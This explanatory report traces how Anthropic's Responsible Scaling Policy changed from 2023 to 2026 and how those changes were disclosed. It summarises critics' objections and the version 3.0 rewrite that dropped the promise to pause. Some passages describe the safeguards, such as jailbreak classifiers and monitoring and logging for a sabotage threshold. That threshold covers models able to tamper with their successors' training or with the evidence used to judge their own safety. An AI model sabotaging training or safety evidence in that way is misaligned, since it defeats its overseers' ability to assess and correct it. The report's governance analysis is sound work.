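# Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the Version History of Its Responsible Scaling Policy

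## What Anthropic publishes, where it is kept, and what it promised about changes

Anthropic is the American AI company that develops the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks from those models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protections should be in place once a model has them. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on policies of this kind.

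Anthropic writes the policy, applies it and can amend it. An outsider who wants to hold the company to its commitments therefore depends on the published text and the record of changes to it. Part of that record is on the RSP page, where Anthropic (2026) lists current and past versions with dated notes, and part is in the policy PDFs. Despite its name, the company's Transparency Hub contains little of the record.

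### The policy as it stood in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, the company's model at the time, which might give some information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 would apply to models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

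Each level required two sets of measures. Before training a model of that level, Anthropic had to have containment measures ready. These were mostly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, the company also had to have deployment measures ready, such as attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help from the model. Version 1.0 applied the label ASL loosely to both models and safeguards. Since version 2.0, ASL has referred only to safeguards, and the trigger for stricter safeguards has been called the capability threshold.

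Under this scheme, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also undertook to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such schemes. The promise lasted until version 3.0, in February 2026.

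To know when to stop, Anthropic said in version 1.0 that it would test a model after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in training methods, so a better algorithm counts as extra hardware. Anthropic also aimed for the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer.

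The numbers fit together. Suppose the real danger begins at an effective compute of $C$. The warning test should then trigger at about $C/6$. A model that only just escapes the warning can grow fourfold before its next test, which takes it to at most

$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2}{3}C,$$

still short of the danger. This was tidier on paper than in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one domain had not aimed to establish the sixfold buffer at all, because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

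The first version of the policy tried to define a concrete test for autonomy. Anthropic planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and listed five placeholders, one of which was to build a fake copy of the company's programming interface that steals customers' access keys. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. If it passed half of the tasks and sufficient containment measures already existed, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. If sufficient measures did not exist yet, it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved overcautious, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy by its formal process before resuming training. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already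 gone beyond that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and offered only a speculative sketch of it. It promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model, so that the next level's evaluations would always be defined in advance. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025.

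### The Transparency Hub

The hub began as a single page. On 26 November 2024, Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that Anthropic had "quietly published" a list of 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months. The full hub followed on 27 February 2025. Plushcap's *Company Data Deep Dive*, an outside index of company blog posts, gives that date for the announcement, and Anthropic (2025) put the same date on the hub's first page of enforcement figures. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, which reproduces the launch text, lists "internal risk management policies" among the hub's subjects, so a reader could reasonably have expected to find the RSP's history there.

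The hub has three parts. The Model Report summarizes each Claude model and links to its system card, the long technical report that Anthropic publishes with the model and that contains the full safety evaluations. Anthropic updates the Model Report when it releases models, not on a fixed schedule. The edition for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, is dated 3 June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The edition dated 2 October 2026 covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as well as older models (Anthropic, 2026).

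The Transparency Hub's summaries include a substantive section on RSP evaluations. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems its staff had solved, compared with the 85% it would expect of a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic uses this score as part of its case that the model falls below the AI research threshold, which covers models that automate or greatly speed up AI research. The entry does not identify which version of the policy Anthropic applied, although Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July.

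System Trust and Reporting, first called Platform Security, describes how Anthropic enforces its usage rules. It covers banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests for data, and it links to reports on misuse. Anthropic publishes the figures promptly every half-year. It posted those for the second half of 2025 on 29 January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and those for the first half of 2026 on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026). Bans rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose from 1,500 to 42,000. This is the best-kept part of the hub, with earlier periods still available, but it has no bearing on the RSP.

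The policy appears in the third part of the hub, Voluntary Commitments, among international codes and pledges that the company has signed. Here Anthropic (2026) describes the RSP in a few paragraphs and distinguishes it from the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which the company uses to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic writes that it updated the policy to version 3.0, the rewrite that ended the promise to pause, "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". The hub gives almost no information about what the revision contained.

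Anthropic keeps half-yearly archives of this page too, but the date at the top of a copy does not always show when its text was last edited. The archived first edition, Anthropic (2024), is dated 19 November 2024. Yet it describes the Anthropic Economic Index as already launched, and Plushcap dates the post on that project to 10 February 2025. Someone evidently edited the page without changing the date. The edit affects no safety commitment, but the outdated date matters a little because Anthropic uses the hub for formal reporting. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire tied to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, Anthropic responds to several questions by referring to sections of the hub, whose text can change afterwards.

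The hub hosts model summaries, enforcement figures and descriptions of commitments, but only links to the system cards. It has no list of RSP versions or account of what changed between them, just a link to the RSP page under "Related content".

### Where a change can leave a trace

In version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic promised to maintain a public RSP page with news about the policy and overviews of its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports. These internal documents justified decisions about a model's level and its protections. Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document, both separate from the policy text. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the risk across all of Anthropic's models. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company does not regard as binding.

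A revision of the policy can appear in four places. Large revisions get an announcement, such as the news post that introduced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The RSP page carries a dated note, usually about a paragraph long. The PDF ends with a cumulative changelog, so the latest policy lists every revision since 2023. Some versions also have a redline, a copy that marks every word added or removed.

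These layers contain different information. The RSP page includes news that would not appear in a changelog because the policy's wording did not change, such as an October 2024 self-review in which the company admitted, among other things, that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The changelog can also include details that the page's notes omit. In its entry for version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions a change to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, which the corresponding note leaves out. The entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers the reader to the announcement.

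Only a redline shows what changed without Anthropic choosing which changes to mention. Anthropic provides one for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The omission is easy to excuse for 2.0 and 3.0, which were rewrites with new structures, because a redline would mark nearly all the text as changed. That excuse doesn't apply to 2.1, a modest update that dropped the ASL-4 promise, where a word-by-word comparison would have been short and useful. Readers can still make their own comparisons, because the RSP page links to the old versions.

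By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The redline column is based on the 26 May 2026 update of the RSP page, which came six weeks before version 3.4 took effect.

| Version | Effective date | Main change | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Rewrite around capability thresholds | No |
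| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; ASL-4 promise dropped | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrite; end of the promise to pause | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside review | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Yes |
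| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again; Risk Report rules adjusted | Later than the page |

### The rules for changing the rules

Under the "Update Process" in Version 1.0, the board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It described a "substantial loosening" only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, the company would consult governments and make its reasons public as far as possible.

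How much this ruled out is debatable. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the emergency clause to mean that only an emergency would justify a large retreat. But Anthropic also reserved the right to make "course corrections" to existing levels and safety measures as it learned more, and it did not say that these could only make the policy stricter. The rule plainly required Anthropic to get board approval, consult the LTBT, and update the public text before changing its practice.

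Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, made the procedure for changes more definite and dropped the emergency clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log.

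The same people propose and approve changes under version 3.4, but Anthropic now promises to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows publication a day later than before. In April 2026 the company added on the RSP page that it would log further changes both there and in the changelog. None of these rules requires a minimum notice period, a redline or an announcement.

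It is also hard to check whether Anthropic kept these promises. The RSP page gives the date each version took effect, and the note on each revision gives the same date, but neither shows when the text went online. An outsider needs evidence from elsewhere to establish that, such as independently archived copies of the page.

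## October 2024 to May 2025: versions 2.0 to 2.2 and the complaint of quiet loosening

Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, was the first test of the rules for changing the policy. Two smaller revisions followed within seven months, and by late May 2025 critics were accusing Anthropic of quietly loosening its commitments. The accusation conflates whether Anthropic disclosed a change, whether many people were likely to see the disclosure, and whether the change did harm. The answers differ across the three versions.

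### Version 2.0

Anthropic announced the rewrite in a news post, added a long note to the RSP page and itemized the changes in the changelog. In the post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company called the new version more flexible and said it was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The post did not list the weakened commitments, which readers had to find in the changelog.

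One of them concerned autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 made this a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation but does not itself require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said in the changelog that it no longer thought abilities at that level warranted ASL-3. It also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their outputs. Other changes strengthened the policy by adding the AI research threshold and a process for staff to report breaches anonymously.

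Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. It also changed how the interval was counted. Anthropic would "routinely" do a preliminary check for a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. It would start a full assessment only if it found either, and that assessment should "ideally" end within about a month.

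In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, objected to the policy's use of the word "routinely". He pointed out that if Anthropic checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not look again until seven and a half. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the update, replied that he read the text as already requiring a full assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman complained that the loose wording made it hard to state what Anthropic had committed to, though he did not doubt the intention.

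Anthropic also replaced many of its specific ASL-3 measures with general standards. Version 1.0 had called for measures such as maximum response times for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and approval of sensitive actions by several people. Version 2.0 instead required the company to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal model weights, and that its deployed models were robust to persistent misuse. Stein-Perlman at first found the security standard too vague. He wanted a policy to pass what he called the LeCun test, named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of catastrophic risk. To pass, a policy should be strict enough to work even at a company whose leaders did not worry about such risk. Another commenter replied that the new text was clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to withstand, and Stein-Perlman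 changed his mind. He now thought that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, so binding a company to particular ones would waste effort.

Stein-Perlman also had praise, above all for the ASL-3 plans that Anthropic published on the RSP page. These partly made up for an older omission. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the think tank RAND had published a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, and Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic never released the list. The October plans included 17 security controls, but Anthropic labelled them non-binding.

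Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, was harsher. He argued that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. His main example was the autonomy trigger, with its 50% pass mark. Stein-Perlman agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but doubted that the old one had been so precise, since its tasks were partly illustrative. The new AI research threshold also included a number, a thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year. Still, Papadatos was right that the policy had moved away from measurable thresholds. Once a company no longer fixes its tests in advance, outsiders have to judge its argument that a model is safe enough instead of checking a score.

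That makes it important who checks the argument. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they inform the board and the LTBT before going ahead. Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. When Stein-Perlman called for strong outside auditing, an Anthropic employee answered that nobody was yet able to do it. A member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disputed this and said the companies' willingness to share access was the bigger obstacle.

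### The failures Anthropic reported, and one it was wrongly accused of

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. The evaluations were finished three days late, and the sixfold buffer was missing. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Finally, some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

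The buffer appears only on the RSP page, while the news post covers the other three. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

The three days matter least. Leaving out standard techniques is more serious, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can wrongly clear it. Anthropic wrote that the risk of substantial underestimation was low, but Stein-Perlman did not believe this. The company's own evaluators had said in their report on Claude 3 Opus that they expected they had substantially underestimated the model. Hubinger conceded the underestimation but said it did not matter because the model was far enough below the thresholds, and Stein-Perlman agreed with that narrower point.

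Stein-Perlman also made an accusation that he later withdrew. In the Claude 3 Opus report, Anthropic called 50% success on a suite of five autonomy tasks a "yellow line", its term for a score beyond which it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the real threshold. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had passed off the binding threshold of version 1.0 as only a warning. Hubinger disagreed, and another commenter checked the policy, which applied the threshold to a whole class of tasks of a certain kind and difficulty and listed the five only as examples. Stein-Perlman apologized, corrected the post and kept the old criticism in a footnote.

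The commenter who settled the matter noticed a real weakness on the way. Suppose that the five tasks are independent draws from the wider class. A model that truly succeeds at half of that class would then pass two or fewer of the five with probability

$$\frac{1+5+10}{32}=\frac{1}{2},$$

so the warning would fail to go off half the time. Even for a model with a true success rate of 60%, it would fail about 32% of the time. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass makes the test more sensitive, but Anthropic had not shown that this was enough.

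Version 2.0 was a prominent revision that weakened the policy in several places, and Anthropic disclosed most of these changes and gave reasons for them. The exception was a change to the ASL-4 promise, which became controversial only after the next revision.

### Version 2.1 and the ASL-4 promise

Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two. Under "Iterative Commitment" in the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it would now reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It had "decided not to maintain" the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance because, it said, dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

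On the RSP page, Anthropic called its 31 March revision "minor updates". The note there repeats the first sentence of the changelog entry almost word for word, including the new commitment, but omits the sentence about the old one. Someone who read only that page would not have learned that Anthropic had ended a commitment. Anthropic has also posted two PDFs of version 2.1 with the same effective date. Both contain the same changelog entry, but only one lists the changelog in its table of contents.

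The promise had already become narrower in version 2.0, and the changelog has no entry for the change. Version 1.0 had worded the promise in three ways: Anthropic would define "ASL-4", or "ASL-4 evaluations", or ASL-4 "capabilities and warning sign evaluations".

| Version | What Anthropic undertook to define | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training an ASL-3 model |
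| 2.0 | Capability thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards | Before deploying a model past the ASL-3 thresholds |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Any further thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would not be enough | In parallel with the upgrade |

Anthropic did not log the change it made in October 2024, when it removed evaluations from the promise and moved the deadline from training to deployment. The closest changelog entry describes the general switch from preset tests to a reasoned case for each model.

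Outsiders did notice version 2.1. Stein-Perlman posted about it as a "minor" update, quoted the whole changelog passage and said part of it confused him. He minded other edits more, such as the removal of a promise to specify in more detail what the AI research threshold would require. One reader replied that the change looked like the start of a slippery slope. The criticism did not spread further until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

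That day the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. Lovely argued that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it released an ASL-3 model, and had not done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article with this reply and a clarification that the change was discussed in a redline linked from the RSP page. The clarification was generous, because the only redline then available compared version 2.2 with 2.1, so the promise could not appear in it as a deletion, only in the old changelog entry at the end.

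Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since version 2.1 contained two that the company expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, one for weapons and one for AI research. But Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, and the policy had none for ASL-4. Replying to a similar complaint elsewhere, an Anthropic employee said that the company had evaluated Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before release and described the tests in the system card. That critic retracted the complaint. Still, a system card published at release doesn't let outsiders see the test before the result, as a definition published in advance would.

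Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards and planned to do so in a later update. A footnote to version 1.0 had explained that "ASL-N" referred mainly to a set of safety measures, so on the loosest of the three wordings Anthropic should have defined those too. The numbering was also confusing, because the threshold called AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4. The employee mistakenly called AI R&D-4 an ASL-4 threshold, and Stein-Perlman noted a similar mistake by the co-founder Jack Clark.

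When Lovely reposted *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken any commitment, since it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution without deciding that Opus 4 needed it. Anthropic had removed the promise to define things in advance seven weeks before Opus 4's release, so it broke no rule then in force. The removal weakened the policy, though the same revision added a commitment, absent from version 2.0, to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Of the changes in this period, this removal best supports the complaint of quiet loosening. Anthropic disclosed it in the changelog, but a reader who relied on the RSP page would have missed it.

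### Version 2.2 and the insider footnote

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It changed one footnote, which specified the insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to guard against. In version 2.1, Anthropic had committed to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it committed to mitigating "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

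A basic insider is someone without access to "systems that process model weights". Anyone who has lasting access, or who can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. Because the term refers to permissions rather than skill, an ordinary engineer who could request access fell outside the standard.

Anthropic disclosed this change better than the previous one. It gave the old and new exclusions in a note on the RSP page and provided a redline. But it called the change a "minor revision" and left the definitions out of the note. In the changelog, it argued that theft by staff adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses. It said that amateurs seeking a bioweapon would more likely get help through a jailbreak than from stolen weights, that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from models that automate research was sabotage by the models themselves.

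Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, rejected both the label and the reasoning. Nobody outside Anthropic knew what share of staff had such access, and he guessed it could be high. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its insiders may struggle to defend against the criminals that the standard still covers. A thief might also want the weights for commercial reasons and then let them spread. A stolen model that could do a junior researcher's work would speed up less careful developers.

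He was also suspicious of the timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company's measures had met the old standard, he asked, why lower it a week before release? He allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but were too burdensome. Version 2.1 did permit interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. To test his suspicion, an outsider would need the date of the decision on Opus 4, which the changelog does not give.

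Greenblatt praised the RSP page for tracking and explaining the changes, thought that most other companies had worse safety policies, and did not think the immediate danger was large. Lovely, in a comment under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, called the insider change the more significant of the two retreats. That seems right, because version 2.2 narrowed a protection just as it was about to apply for the first time, whereas version 2.1 ended a duty to plan ahead.

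Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, later raised another objection to the new wording. He pointed out that Anthropic still promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran machines that held its weights. An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorized access at those companies counted as insiders and were out of scope. Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The policy gives Habryka some support, because it covers partners' computing environments under a separate requirement. The employee conceded that his own reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for clearer wording.

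### The ASL-3 activation report

Alongside Opus 4, Anthropic published a report on its new protections, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It explained there that it had decided to prepare them after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. So Anthropic knew well before 14 May that its next leading model would fall under the standard whose footnote it was editing. This is consistent with Greenblatt's suspicion, but Anthropic could also have found a flaw in its rule while preparing to apply it.

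The report is most detailed on misuse. Separate AI models, called classifiers, screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Slower monitoring catches some of what gets through, and Anthropic pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks that work across many requests. A table shows which measures are meant to satisfy each of the seven criteria in the deployment standard. On security, Anthropic lists limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions.

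Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging them, so an outsider cannot judge whether the classifiers block the right things. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was still determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2.

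## February 2026: version 3.0 openly drops the promise to pause

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model needed them. By the following winter, it had similar difficulty ruling out that a model had reached a threshold for AI research. Version 2.2 of the policy had two such thresholds. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

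In a note of 10 February 2026 on the RSP page, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It repeated from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence, and added that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. For this reason, when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 with the note, five days after releasing the model on 5 February. Customers therefore had the model before outsiders could read the assessment, though Anthropic mentioned no deadline when it described the promise.

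Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The rewrite removed both AI R&D-4 and the duty to write an affirmative case.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 replaces that promise with a table of four dangerous abilities. For each ability, the table lists Anthropic's own plans alongside what the company thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic hopes to meet the industry-wide recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

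Anthropic's own plans are firmest for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Whatever its competitors do, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, it will extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection.

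The recommendation for novel weapons is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak its models or cause a catastrophe by stealing them. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to level 4 on a RAND scale, which means protection against theft by states. The old policy called this the ASL-4 security standard and said Anthropic itself would have to meet it.

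A new sabotage threshold applies to models with enough access inside an AI company to tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence used to judge their own safety. Anthropic promises to describe the risk, and how it monitors that risk, in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the industry standard for this threshold too, but does not guarantee it.

The last row replaces both AI research thresholds with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. By the time a model reaches it, Anthropic plans to be logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It recommends stricter controls for the industry, which even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

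Version 3.0 has no redline, so a reader has to compare the two PDFs, checking whether each safeguard required in version 2.2 is now listed among the company's plans or among the recommendations. GovAI did much of this work, and most of the comparison below comes from its analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or release | No general promise; delay in two scenarios |
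| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept regardless of competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| Affirmative case on misalignment | Required at AI R&D-4 | Similar argument recommended to the industry |
| Sabotage by models | No threshold of its own | Separate threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |

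Anthropic announced the largest change prominently and explained it in the policy's introduction. Smaller changes are easier to miss. The new policy drops radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the old text's references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for these removals, and the changelog does not list them individually.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the company defines by the new AI research threshold.

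If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it instead had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

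Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic fears most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Because both depend on positive evidence, they also don't cover cases where Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. The company admits that it will often not know which situation it is in. Under a third commitment, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but this would not necessarily involve any delay.

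GovAI also noted that Anthropic does not specify what would happen if it failed to carry out its plans, such as maintaining ASL-3 protections. The old policy called for a pause in that case.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause with more disclosure. A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risk, which includes any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its precautions, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where its practice departed from the previous report.

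Because the reports come every three to six months, Anthropic may release several models between them. If it publicly deploys one that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. For an internal model, it has 30 days from the date it determines that the model qualifies, a date outsiders cannot see.

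The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They need the explicit approval of the board and the LTBT only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

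Anthropic may redact a report to meet legal obligations or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders or the LTBT decide whether the redactions would do so, although many employees see the full text and can object.

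The terms of the review are strong. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete text within a week of the board receiving it, and may publish criticism of the company. But Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days and does not promise to wait for them before acting.

The non-binding goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap cover security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. It also commits to keeping old editions online and discussing changes and missed goals in the next Risk Report, so readers should be able to spot a lowered goal by comparing editions or reading that report. GovAI welcomed the concrete near-term goals because Anthropic had never properly defined the ASL-4 standards they replaced. It also warned that Anthropic would be setting its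 own goals and grading its own work.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do, so if careful ones paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes the interview, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

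Anthropic's old promise was to have specified safeguards in place and to keep risk at an acceptable level. Some coverage made this promise sound stricter than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that Anthropic would have had to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. He thought protecting model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years would require a pause, possibly of several years, or something equally drastic. He also described enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because finding otherwise could have forced Anthropic to stop. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable calls, but his account is a reason to read the older system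 cards with some care, especially where Anthropic cleared a model by what it admitted was a subjective judgement.

Karnofsky also argued that a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. He gave biological weapons as an example. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a company that paused alone in such a period to look alarmist and mainly help its rivals.

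GovAI largely accepts this reasoning. Its analysts think that if keeping up with competitors mattered that much to Anthropic, the company would probably have invoked an exception and gone ahead anyway, and would then have had an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it was better to drop the promise openly. But they also see a drawback, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report in which Anthropic admits high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and think that a company with this view of competition should push harder for regulation.

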